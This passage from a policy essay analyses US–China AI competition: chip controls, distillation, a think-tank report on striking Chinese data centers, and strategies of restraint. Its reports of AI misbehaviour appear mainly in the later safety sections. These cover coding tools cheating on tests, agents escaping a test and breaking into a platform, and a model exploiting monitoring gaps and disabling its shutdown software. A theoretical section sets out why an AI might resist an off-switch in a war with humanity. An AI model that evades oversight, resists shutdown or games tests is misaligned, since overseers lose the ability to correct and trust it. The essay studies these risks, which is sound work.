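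Chinese developers may also be copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. According to the Associated Press (2026), three American security agencies issued an advisory in September accusing DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of distilling leading American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China rejected the accusation. It had already rejected a similar one about Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July. In that reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

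If the accusations are true, distillation adds to *a*, the time the follower gains, but it isn't clearly a response to the controls, because copying costs less than original research whether or not chips are scarce. Distillation also keeps the follower behind, because a developer can copy a model only after somebody else has built it.

### Whether the gap shrank

The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed quickly at first. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used ratings from a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI previewed its first model trained to reason at length, and DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later.

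Since then the gap has changed much less. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Wildeford and Delaney's 2025 figure of about six months is close to that average. In August 2026 a CNAS report, citing Epoch AI, still described the American lead as a matter of months.

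These figures compare the best models that each country has released, so they leave out unreleased models and most uses of AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American debate focuses on chips, leading models and cloud computing, which makes the United States look stronger than it does in a broader view of AI.

The American lead narrowed in 2024 and early 2025 while the chip controls were in force, but China might have caught up even faster with unlimited chips. To know whether the controls lengthened the lead, one has to estimate what it would have been without them.

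#### The case that controls lengthened the lead

American developers have far more computing power than Chinese ones. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. American companies also plan to spend far more. Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, compared company plans in testimony to a House committee in April 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each.

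A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of chips might put China about 14 months behind the United States. Epoch AI estimated China's share of AI computing power at about 15% in 2025, a fifth of the American share. The computing power behind the best models has recently grown about fourfold each year. If computing power were all that mattered and China's supply grew at the same rate, China would need log 5 / log 4 = 1.16 years to reach the current American level. The measured gap between Chinese and American models is half that, so either Chinese developers make up the rest through efficiency and copying, or national totals overstate their disadvantage.

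On the same assumptions, losing half its chips would set a follower back six months. Suppose the controls have halved China's supply, and scarcity has made its engineers 50% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. The extra efficiency recovers about three and a half months, so the American lead is still two and a half months longer than it would have been without the controls. Chinese engineers would have to double their efficiency to cancel the loss, or more than double it if American developers copied their methods.

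This probably overstates the effect, because Chan blames China's chip shortage on limited capital as well as on the controls. Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought more American chips, but probably not as many as their American competitors.

There is also direct evidence of delay. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. The attempt failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model. The continued smuggling and renting of American chips suggest that other developers also prefer them, since they would probably not go to the trouble if Chinese chips were as good and plentiful.

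#### The case that controls shortened it

The argument against the controls depends on their long-run effects. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy from Huawei when they could buy from Nvidia. The controls gave Huawei customers and the Chinese government a reason to subsidize it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He had an interest in selling more chips, but Huawei did gain from the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is also critical of them.

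The controls may also have had a cost for the leader (*c* in the earlier formula). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after the United States blocked sales of its H20 chip to China. But American AI developers may have gained, because overbooked factories could make chips for them instead of for China.

Beijing's response to the H20 shows how both cases can be partly right. When Washington offered to resume sales in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip, apparently accepting less computing power in the short term for a stronger chip industry later. Mao's planners made a similar choice when they moved factories into the mountains. But China protected its bomb program from the burden of that move, whereas its AI developers have had to bear some of the burden of self-sufficiency.

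So far, the delay has probably outweighed the acceleration. That could change if Huawei and its suppliers learn to produce good chips in large numbers, because the United States would then lose both the delay and its means of control. A leader that expects the contest to end within two or three years has less reason to worry about this than one that expects it to last for decades.

### A report about stopping Chinese AGI

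An episode in August and September 2026 came closer to testing a declared preemptive posture, although the declaration came from a think tank. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, examined how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. One of its nine recommendations was to "conduct a scenario exercise" testing when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Others were to create diplomatic channels with China and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China developed it first.

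The report, published on August 27, also discussed attacks. *"Reckless in the Extreme"* (2026), from the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Net, says the report's diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military options included bombing Chinese data centers before China had AGI. At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need for such action. He also acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war.

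Press coverage simplified Stokes's argument. *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), on the German technology site WinFuture, announced a "crazy proposal" that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, summarized the idea as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database said that the think tank "proposes" strikes. A Chinese official relying on this coverage would have seen a firmer threat than Stokes had made, and no mention of his diplomatic channels.

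Some of the threats Stokes discussed would also come from a state that is behind, rather than from the leader. Wilkins quotes a passage about sabotage by a "laggard state," and strikes came up in a scenario where a surprise Chinese breakthrough puts the United States in danger of being overtaken. This is close to the case in which Hendrycks and Khoja's argument from self-defense is strongest. Chinese commentators mostly ignored that the discussion of strikes assumed such a breakthrough.

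#### Chinese reactions

Hu Xijin, a retired editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, wrote the most detailed reply. In *If the US Strikes Chinese Data Centers, Hit Back at Its Homeland* (2026), Hu argued that Stokes represented a circle of Americans who would do anything to preserve their country's dominance and who might return to government at any time. Hu wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war, and should strike American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as targets in the United States, using long-range missiles with conventional warheads. Hu also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and hoped it would get there before 2030, the date the Pentagon had forecast.

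Hu insisted that more missiles were a way to avoid war, because only a firm and well-prepared China could make Americans afraid to start one. This argument applies the deterrence model to the United States. Stokes's readiness to plan strikes rests on the same belief that the other side responds to strength. If both governments acted on that belief, the result would be what the spiral model describes.

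Hu responded by asking for missiles and warheads rather than faster AI research or better-hidden data centers. The formula *d* − *a* − *c* would count this kind of response only if China actually retaliated, but a larger Chinese nuclear arsenal harms the United States even if the American lead in AI stays the same. However, Hu had called for a faster nuclear buildup many times before the CNAS report, which gave him a new argument for it.

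Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Research Institute, was calmer. In Kankan News' *Wild Talk of Attacking Chinese Data Centers Shows US Anxiety* (2026), Peng objected that Americans were treating AGI like a nuclear weapon, when it would be a foundation for almost all future technology, much like the internet. Peng thought the report showed that the United States was becoming impatient, and seems to have found this almost encouraging.

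Huaqiao Net pointed out that a think tank report was not a US government decision, but said that discussing strikes so openly poisoned the atmosphere. Chinese officials seem to have said nothing publicly about the report. They may have dismissed it, or preferred not to dignify it with a reply shortly before Xi was due to visit Washington.

There is also no public sign that China moved data centers, protected them better or changed its research plans because of the report. This is weak evidence that a threat has no effect, because three months is too short a time to build much and a government that wanted to hide its projects would not announce such changes. The episode shows how Chinese commentators interpret talk of prevention, but it is a poor guide to what the government would do if an American president said the same thing.

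#### Fears that came before the report

Chinese officials were already accusing the United States of preparing sabotage. In March 2026, after reports that the Pentagon wanted AI companies' help to search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026). On the day CNAS published its report, a ministry spokesman cited an alleged American intrusion into China's national time service. Legal Daily's *Foreign Ministry Strongly Dissatisfied* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Americans were placing themselves inside critical infrastructure to prepare for large-scale sabotage. He was responding to an American accusation that Chinese hackers had broken into US government agencies, so he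 may have been partly trying to change the subject.

China responds to economic measures in similar language. *Foreign Ministry Rebuts US Officials* (China.com, 2026) reports that three days earlier, the same spokesman had called American officials' attacks on Chinese technology companies "technological bullying". When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that democracies should slow AI development only as much as they could without losing their lead over China, the ministry accused him of fear-mongering and confrontation. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) also quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University, who warned against using AI governance to lock in existing advantages. These reactions suggest that Chinese officials and scholars can see even an American proposal to slow down as a plan to stay ahead.

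These statements are public diplomacy, and officials have reasons to exaggerate their alarm. But if the statements reflect real beliefs, an American declaration would confirm what Beijing already suspects. Critics could then easily show that the rival sees a threat, which is the first step in their argument. They would have more difficulty showing that the declaration caused the fear, because much of it would have existed anyway.

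### Whether China is racing to AGI

The headlines also left out the report's doubts about how much China wants AGI. Stokes examined Chinese policy in four ways and found a confused picture. AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it was not the "North Star" for the Chinese AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be. American Affairs, a policy journal, similarly contrasts the American idea of a sprint to AGI with the way Chinese leaders discuss the technology's potential. Chan told Congress that the United States would have a decisive advantage if the competition depended only on computing power and AGI. Chinese companies and planners therefore have reason to compete on something else, such as using AI in factories.

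If this is right, a threat aimed specifically at AGI would worry Beijing less. Chinese officials who don't expect AGI soon might think the Americans were threatening a project China didn't have. They would also have less reason than American officials to believe the leader in AI could use AGI to dominate everyone else.

This argument has two limits. First, the data centers that might one day train AGI already serve Chinese shoppers, hospitals and offices. As Peng's comparison with the internet suggests, Beijing would see an attack on them as an attack on the economy, whatever the Americans called it. Second, a government that isn't yet racing has more room to speed up than one already working at full capacity. Chinese doubts about AGI therefore make a threat less likely to alarm Beijing, but more damaging to the American lead if it does.

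Victor Gao, vice-president of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in September that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026). He expected open-source AI and China's control of rare earths to help prevent it. Preventing another country's dominance is a more modest goal than winning a race, and Beijing could pursue it by staying close behind the leader.

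### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States discussed AI more in 2026 than they had before, which suggests that American pressure has not produced only hostility. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and agreed to set up talks between their governments. In late September, about three weeks after Stokes's event, they agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

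Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington restricted remote access to American chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug. After returning, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

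Supporters of pressure can fairly say that four years of chip controls did not prevent any of this. The controls did not end unofficial contacts either. *AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the United States* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. A follower under pressure can evidently smuggle chips, subsidize its own industry and negotiate at the same time.

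But Washington may have eased the pressure to protect the talks, as Trump's explanation for the delay over Megaspeed and his willingness to sell the H200 both suggest. *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), from the Singapore broadcaster CNA, cites analysts who expect the new chip curbs to test the relationship, and the curbs' full effect would show only later. The Shenzhen meeting is therefore poor evidence that talks would survive much harsher measures, such as declaring that the US is ready to sabotage Chinese data centers.

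The agreements are also narrow. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the two leaders were still far apart on common rules. In 1969, China agreed to talks with the Soviet Union but then moved its leaders out of Beijing because it feared an attack. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly promised to leave the other's AI projects alone, and a dialogue about AI accidents or human control of weapons would not include that promise.

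## Whether followers under threat build less safe AI

An American threat to sabotage Chinese AI could make AI accidents more likely, even though Washington and Beijing now have a channel for discussing them. A developer that expects an attack may cut its safety work, shut out independent testers, spread its systems across more sites than it can supervise, or release a system before checking it properly. Companies already take some of these risks for commercial reasons, so the question is how much more risk a threat adds.

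### Less time and money for safety work

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, argues in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition already makes AI companies cut corners. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. By 2025, they typically reported external testing lasting a few days to a few weeks.

Companies may have become better at testing. Brundage accepts this as part of the explanation, but argues that if testing had improved enough, companies would be fixing more of the detectable faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes cheated on programming problems. His argument isn't conclusive, because newer models can also do more, which gives testers more to check.

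Brundage also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), these three companies and Meta have since weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

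None of this was a response to threats of sabotage, so it shows only that rivalry can make developers less careful. The index also allows a rough comparison between followers under foreign pressure and followers without it. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June 2026. The three Chinese companies work under American chip controls. Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral also trail the leaders, but no foreign government is trying to slow them down.

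| Group | Scores (4.3 is the maximum) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 | 2.32 |
| Followers outside China | Meta 1.32, xAI 0.65, Mistral 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Chinese followers | Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, DeepSeek 0.47 | 0.74 |

Followers score much worse than leaders, but the Chinese followers score about as well as the others. DeepSeek and xAI have both fallen from a D to an F since the previous edition. If American pressure had made Chinese developers much more careless, the gap between Chinese and other followers would probably be larger.

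However, the groups are tiny, and the grades depend mainly on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. Chip controls are also mild pressure compared with a threat to destroy data centers. A developer facing that threat would have to pay for guards, backup sites and spare machines, and unless its government covered the full cost, some of the money could come from its safety research budget.

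### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Chinese developers already publish very little about safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Researchers could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

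Outsiders can still test many Chinese models, because anyone can use them. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations on a new DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's public interface. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave the group no money and no inside access. Fangcun found that the model was safer than its predecessors in several tests but could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

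Open models can even help a rival country deal with its own accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, a model from China's Z.ai that anyone can download, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

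A follower that stopped releasing its models for fear of attack would end this kind of help and scrutiny. Four years of chip controls have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing and promoting open models, but those companies have a reason to be open because they want customers. A government that expected sabotage would probably set up a secret state project, which would not have that reason.

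Secrecy also stops developers learning from each other's accidents. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, observes that neither country can see much of the risk in what the other is building, and recommends that companies and researchers exchange safety information directly. A threat of sabotage would make that exchange harder to justify, because a frank accident report can reveal a system's capabilities and weaknesses.

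A threat may also discredit valid warnings about AI. Beijing has already dismissed some American ones as attempts to hold China back. If the US government had also threatened to wreck Chinese data centers, Chinese engineers would find it harder to persuade their superiors that the dangers of AI were real.

### More sites to supervise

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the supervisors of a data center have a 2% chance each year of missing a serious problem with its AI. If a developer disperses its work from one site to 20 equally well supervised sites, the annual chance that at least one team misses something rises from 2% to about 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). The true figure could be higher, since people who understand AI safety are scarce and a developer would struggle to staff 20 good teams. However, smaller sites might run less capable systems, so that each failure did less harm.

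Hardening can create a different problem, because an AI designed to keep running after an attacker destroys one site is also harder for its own developer to shut down. Each backup copy could also be stolen, and Brundage warns that thieves may use a stolen model more recklessly than its owner would. These arguments rest more on engineering than on experience, so they are the least tested part of the case against a preemptive posture.

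### Gambling when losing looks fatal

People take bigger risks when all their options look like losses. In a 1979 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. The average loss from the gamble is larger, at 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. A follower that expects the leader to suppress it anyway is choosing among losses, so it may also take bigger risks. But the subjects were individuals making hypothetical choices about money. A government has advisers and procedures that may restrain it.

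A threat can also give a follower good reason to rush. Suppose a follower has a finished system with a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and three more months of testing would reduce that to 10%. Without a threat, it should wait, because waiting raises its chance of success from 80% to 90%. Now suppose there is a 5% chance each month that the leader destroys the project before release. Waiting then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.95³, or about 77%, so the follower does better to release the system immediately and take the 80% chance.

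This result assumes the follower considers a disaster no worse than losing its project. If success is worth 1 and losing the project is worth 0, the follower should keep testing as long as it values a disaster at about −0.25 or lower. Most governments would presumably consider an AI catastrophe much worse than a wrecked data center, but they might not if they believed the leader would use its victory to dominate them permanently. A leader can therefore make this gamble less likely by credibly assuring followers about how it would treat them if they lost.

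### Mayak and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union built its first bomb in a hurry and in secret, and safety suffered at the Mayak complex in the Urals, which made the plutonium. In 1949 Mayak began dumping liquid radioactive waste into the Techa River. The dumping was worst in 1950 and 1951, and it exposed about 124,000 people downstream to radiation. Much of this happened because the authorities rushed to make plutonium before they had adequate ways to store the waste. Secrecy prolonged the harm, since officials did not tell villagers what was in the water. The government eventually moved about 7,500 of them.

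On September 29, 1957, a tank of highly radioactive waste exploded at Mayak. Its cooling had failed, corroded instruments gave no proper warning, and the waste dried out and overheated. The fallout reached an area where about 270,000 people lived. Around 10,000 had to leave their homes, most of them only after months in contaminated villages.

By then the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, so the rush to build a first weapon can explain the explosion only indirectly, through the poor equipment and habits it left behind. Secrecy had a clearer effect on what followed. Moscow did not acknowledge the accident until 1989, so engineers elsewhere could not learn from it. When the exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described it in 1976, the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish.

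A reactor caught fire at Windscale in Britain 11 days after the Mayak explosion. The British were also hurrying, to make material for a hydrogen bomb and win back American nuclear cooperation, although nobody was threatening to attack the plant. The government withheld the full inquiry report for 30 years, but it banned the sale of local milk within days and published a summary that autumn. Haste was dangerous in both countries, but people near Windscale learned about the danger much sooner than people near Mayak did.

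Secrecy mattered more than haste in the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. In April 1979, spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city, which had more than a million inhabitants, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet biological weapons program and then defected, heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and that the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. If this secondhand account is right, the cause was a careless mistake during routine work.

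The laboratory's work had to be secret because it violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union had joined. Because of this secrecy, no foreign inspector could check the laboratory. After the leak, officials blamed contaminated meat and the KGB seized hospital records, so doctors treated patients without knowing how they had been infected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

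Fear of the United States influenced both programs. Stalin wanted to end the American nuclear monopoly, and Alibek and his colleagues believed the Americans were secretly making biological weapons too. But neither site was responding to a declared threat of attack, and the Soviet government tolerated severe pollution from ordinary factories as well. The two cases are good evidence that hurried, secret projects are dangerous, but weak evidence that a threat from a rival makes them more dangerous.

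### Reasons a threatened follower might take more care

A developer that fears sabotage has good reason to restrict access to its models, check its staff and log activity on its networks. Brundage cites a RAND finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers. Better security would make it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model or an intruder to tamper with its training. Some of the same measures could help contain an AI system that tried to escape. The benefit is limited because security staff looking for spies may not recognize misalignment, and tight security also tends to keep out independent testers.

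Secrecy and dispersal may also slow the follower down, which would give it more time to notice problems. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams that know nothing about anyone's capabilities take more care than teams that know everyone's.

The best objection is that a follower has its own reasons to keep control of its AI. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, a superintelligence that escaped control might end up ruling everyone, including the state that built it. China's leaders have particular reason to worry about a technology they can't control, because they value political order so highly.

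Chinese policymakers have taken the danger more seriously while American pressure has continued. In September 2024, China's internet regulators said in a safety framework that future AI might copy itself, acquire outside resources and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added the principle of preventing loss of control. The Straits Times reports that in May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to improve their ability to detect and block improper behavior. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project to test models for safety.

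China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has also called for a "comprehensive security barrier" around AI, according to Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests*. Chen's article treated advanced American models as a danger to China's critical infrastructure, so in this case fear of a rival's AI and concern for AI safety went together. By December, Thorbecke thought Chinese AI companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue (*The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

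These policies show that chip controls did not stop Beijing from working on safety, but rules may have little effect on what developers do. The Future of Life Institute criticized Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for relying on government guidance instead of doing enough safety research themselves. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A government that expects to control its AI may see little danger in hurrying.

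Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American companies. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. If followers learn caution mainly by seeing dangerous behavior in their own systems, a threatened follower could first see such behavior when it is least willing to slow down.

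### When the threatened party is an AI system

An AI system could also be the follower, with humanity as the leader that threatens to suppress it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies Fearon's bargaining model of war to this case. He assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with ours and can reason strategically. He also assumes that they are about as powerful as humanity, because much weaker systems would pose little danger and much stronger ones would not need to bargain.

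War destroys resources, so a peaceful division normally suits both sides better, unless both are too confident of winning. Suppose fighting would destroy 20% of the resources in dispute and each side is 70% sure that it would win. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total from war and would reject a smaller share. Satisfying both would take 1.12 times the total, so no peaceful division can do it.

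Goldstein thinks people and AI systems are especially likely to disagree like this. Tests of AI are a poor guide to how a conflict would go, people understand little about how the systems work, and no such conflict has happened before. Many people may also overestimate their chances because they cannot imagine an AI system as an opponent.

Even if both sides agreed about the odds, the commitment problem would remain. Because AI systems are improving, humans might attack early, and the AI systems, expecting this, might attack first. An off-switch doesn't easily solve this, because an AI system that accepts one gives up much of its power to resist later demands. Giving the AI a limited right to improve itself creates the opposite problem, since even a small improvement strengthens it in the next round of bargaining.

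A war of this kind could also be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the restrained side gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side should limit its fighting only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

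Goldstein's proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, and property rights that would let AI systems gain from trade with people. Property rights can work against the limits on growth, because an AI system can use what it owns to become more powerful. Unlike states dealing with rival states, developers can also try to change an AI system's goals through training, though nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

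Current AI systems are far from the opponents that Goldstein describes, but some resist being shut down. In Fangcun's tests, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the DeepSeek model disabled the shutdown software 39% of the time. When the testers told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Fangcun attributed the behavior to the model's drive to finish its task, a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The model often seemed to recognize that it was in a test, so it might act differently in ordinary use.

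A threat from a rival state could make this problem harder to manage. If a follower relied on its AI to detect and repel sabotage, switching the AI off would leave the follower open to attack. The follower might therefore keep running a system it had begun to distrust.

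## Whether restraint and reassurance protect a lead better

A follower that did not expect sabotage would have less reason to keep running an AI system it distrusted. A leader could reassure followers by promising not to attack, or by protecting its own projects instead of threatening theirs. It could also keep the ability to attack and say nothing about it. These alternatives have drawbacks too, and like a preemptive posture, they affect the lead, rivals' openness and safety.

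### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, describes three strategies a state can use to avert attacks on its AI development. Such attacks matter to a leader because a successful one adds to *c*, the time the leader loses.

The first, "protect and preempt", makes an attack look likely to fail. It includes active defenses, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. The leader pays for most of this in advance, and a rival can still attack whichever point the leader left weak. Protection also deters poorly if attacking is cheap. For example, if wrecking a project is worth 100 to a rival and an attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile at any cost below 1. Mueller's first strategy also includes striking a rival's offensive capabilities before the rival can use them, so a leader can adopt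 a preemptive posture while thinking only about defense.

The second strategy, "threaten and respond", relies on retaliation. The United States already pays for forces that could retaliate, which may make this cheaper than hardening every data center. But a state that is losing the race might gladly accept equal damage to both sides' AI, so the leader would have to threaten something worse, which is harder to believe. Nor would such a threat restrain an attacker that expects to stay anonymous.

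The third strategy, "reassure and reward", makes leaving the leader alone more attractive than attacking it. The leader might share technology, open its work to scrutiny or deliberately leave its data centers exposed. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe actions over words. Rewards work best if they continue only while the rival behaves well. The United States would find it difficult to leave its data centers exposed, because private companies own most of the infrastructure and much of it is redundant.

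A leader cannot fully protect itself, reassure its rivals and prepare to retaliate all at once. Strong protection removes the vulnerability that would reassure rivals, and forces built to retaliate can look like forces built to strike first. Mueller therefore favors measures that help one strategy without damaging the others, such as better ways to identify an attacker.

Mueller also argues that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how close it really is. He advises a leader with an insecure rival not to oversell the military potential of AGI, though AI companies attract investment by doing so. The rival may also be less worried than the leader assumes. Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. A Chinese government with that plan would have little reason to attack American data centers unless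 the United States threatened Chinese ones.

### Strategies that rely on resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and the United States could make this official doctrine. The United States would refrain from using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. It would also gather intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so as not to fall decisively behind, and make its society and AI industry more resilient.

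Resilience is the most important of these elements. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so he worries less about one decisive moment than about a growing series of attacks and accidents. Better cybersecurity and disaster recovery would help against all of them. The United States would also keep enough capacity to retaliate that nobody could expect to attack its AI without being punished.

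Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience. Their strategy combines a tougher AI industry with the means to counter new AI-enabled weapons. It is meant to avoid disaster however the race develops and to leave the government with as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it down. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, another RAND strategy, "Freedom of Action", also tries to keep options open, partly by building tools to verify future agreements.

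Resilience might not reassure Beijing. Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersal, which Beijing could mistake for preparations for a first strike, much as the Chinese team in Swaine's simulation misread the movement of an aircraft carrier.

A leader in AI could partly solve this problem by disclosing how much computing power it had while keeping some of the locations secret. Nuclear missile submarines are a precedent. They are hard to find at sea, which makes a first strike against them futile, but during the Cold War each side could count the other's submarines as they were built. Backup power and spare equipment are less of a problem because they can't be used to attack anyone.

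### The price of restraint

The earlier worked example, in which the leader was 15 months from some capability and the follower 24, allows a rough comparison, though all the numbers here are invented. Suppose resilience slows a restrained leader by 5%, while a leader that makes threats slows by 10% because it also has to prepare for retaliation. Secrecy and dispersal again slow a threatened follower by 15%.

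| Leader's approach | Follower's response | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | Carries on as before | 8.2 months |
| Restraint | Relaxes and works 5% more slowly | 9.5 months |
| Restraint and more chip sales | Works 10% faster | 6.0 months |
| Threat | Urgency adds 10% to its speed | 9.0 months |
| Threat | Urgency adds 30% to its speed | 5.1 months |

If restraint leaves the follower's speed unchanged, it protects the lead better than a threat whenever the threat would add more than about 13.5% in urgency. The form of reassurance also matters, as the third row shows, because leaving a follower alone reduces the lead only a little while giving it computing power reduces the lead a lot.

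CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* favors restraint partly because it does not regard Chinese AI as an existential threat to the United States. It recommends less punitive economic measures, noting that China controls 98% of the global gallium supply and processes 90% of the world's rare earths. A conflict over these materials would slow American developers too. But the third row of the table is a reason to be cautious about relaxing chip controls in return.

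A leader may also give up less for resilience than the table assumes. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that AI accidents will be normal and that even a modest advantage in coping with them could grow into a decisive one. A country that recovers quickly from accidents can keep using AI while others stop to repair the damage. If so, the leader would regain some of the 5%, though over years rather than the months in this example.

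Restraint could also make a given lead safer. In the full-information model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader that reduced enmity by 10% could lose 10% of its advantage and still be just as careful.

The effect on openness would probably be smaller. Companies would still hide their work from competitors and thieves, as players in Intelligence Rising did without any declared threat. The main gain would be in inspections, because a follower that believed it was safe from attack would be less afraid of revealing targets.

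### Whether a faster, more open race would be steadier

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who wrote another chapter of the collection, thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, in what she calls the "pre-AGI zone". During this period, states don't know how far their rivals have got or what they would fight over, so they assume the worst. The longer this period lasts, the more chances there are for a mistake. A faster race could therefore be more stable, provided governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, computing power and similar indicators. Kreps also hopes AGI would help by forecasting how rivals would react in a crisis.

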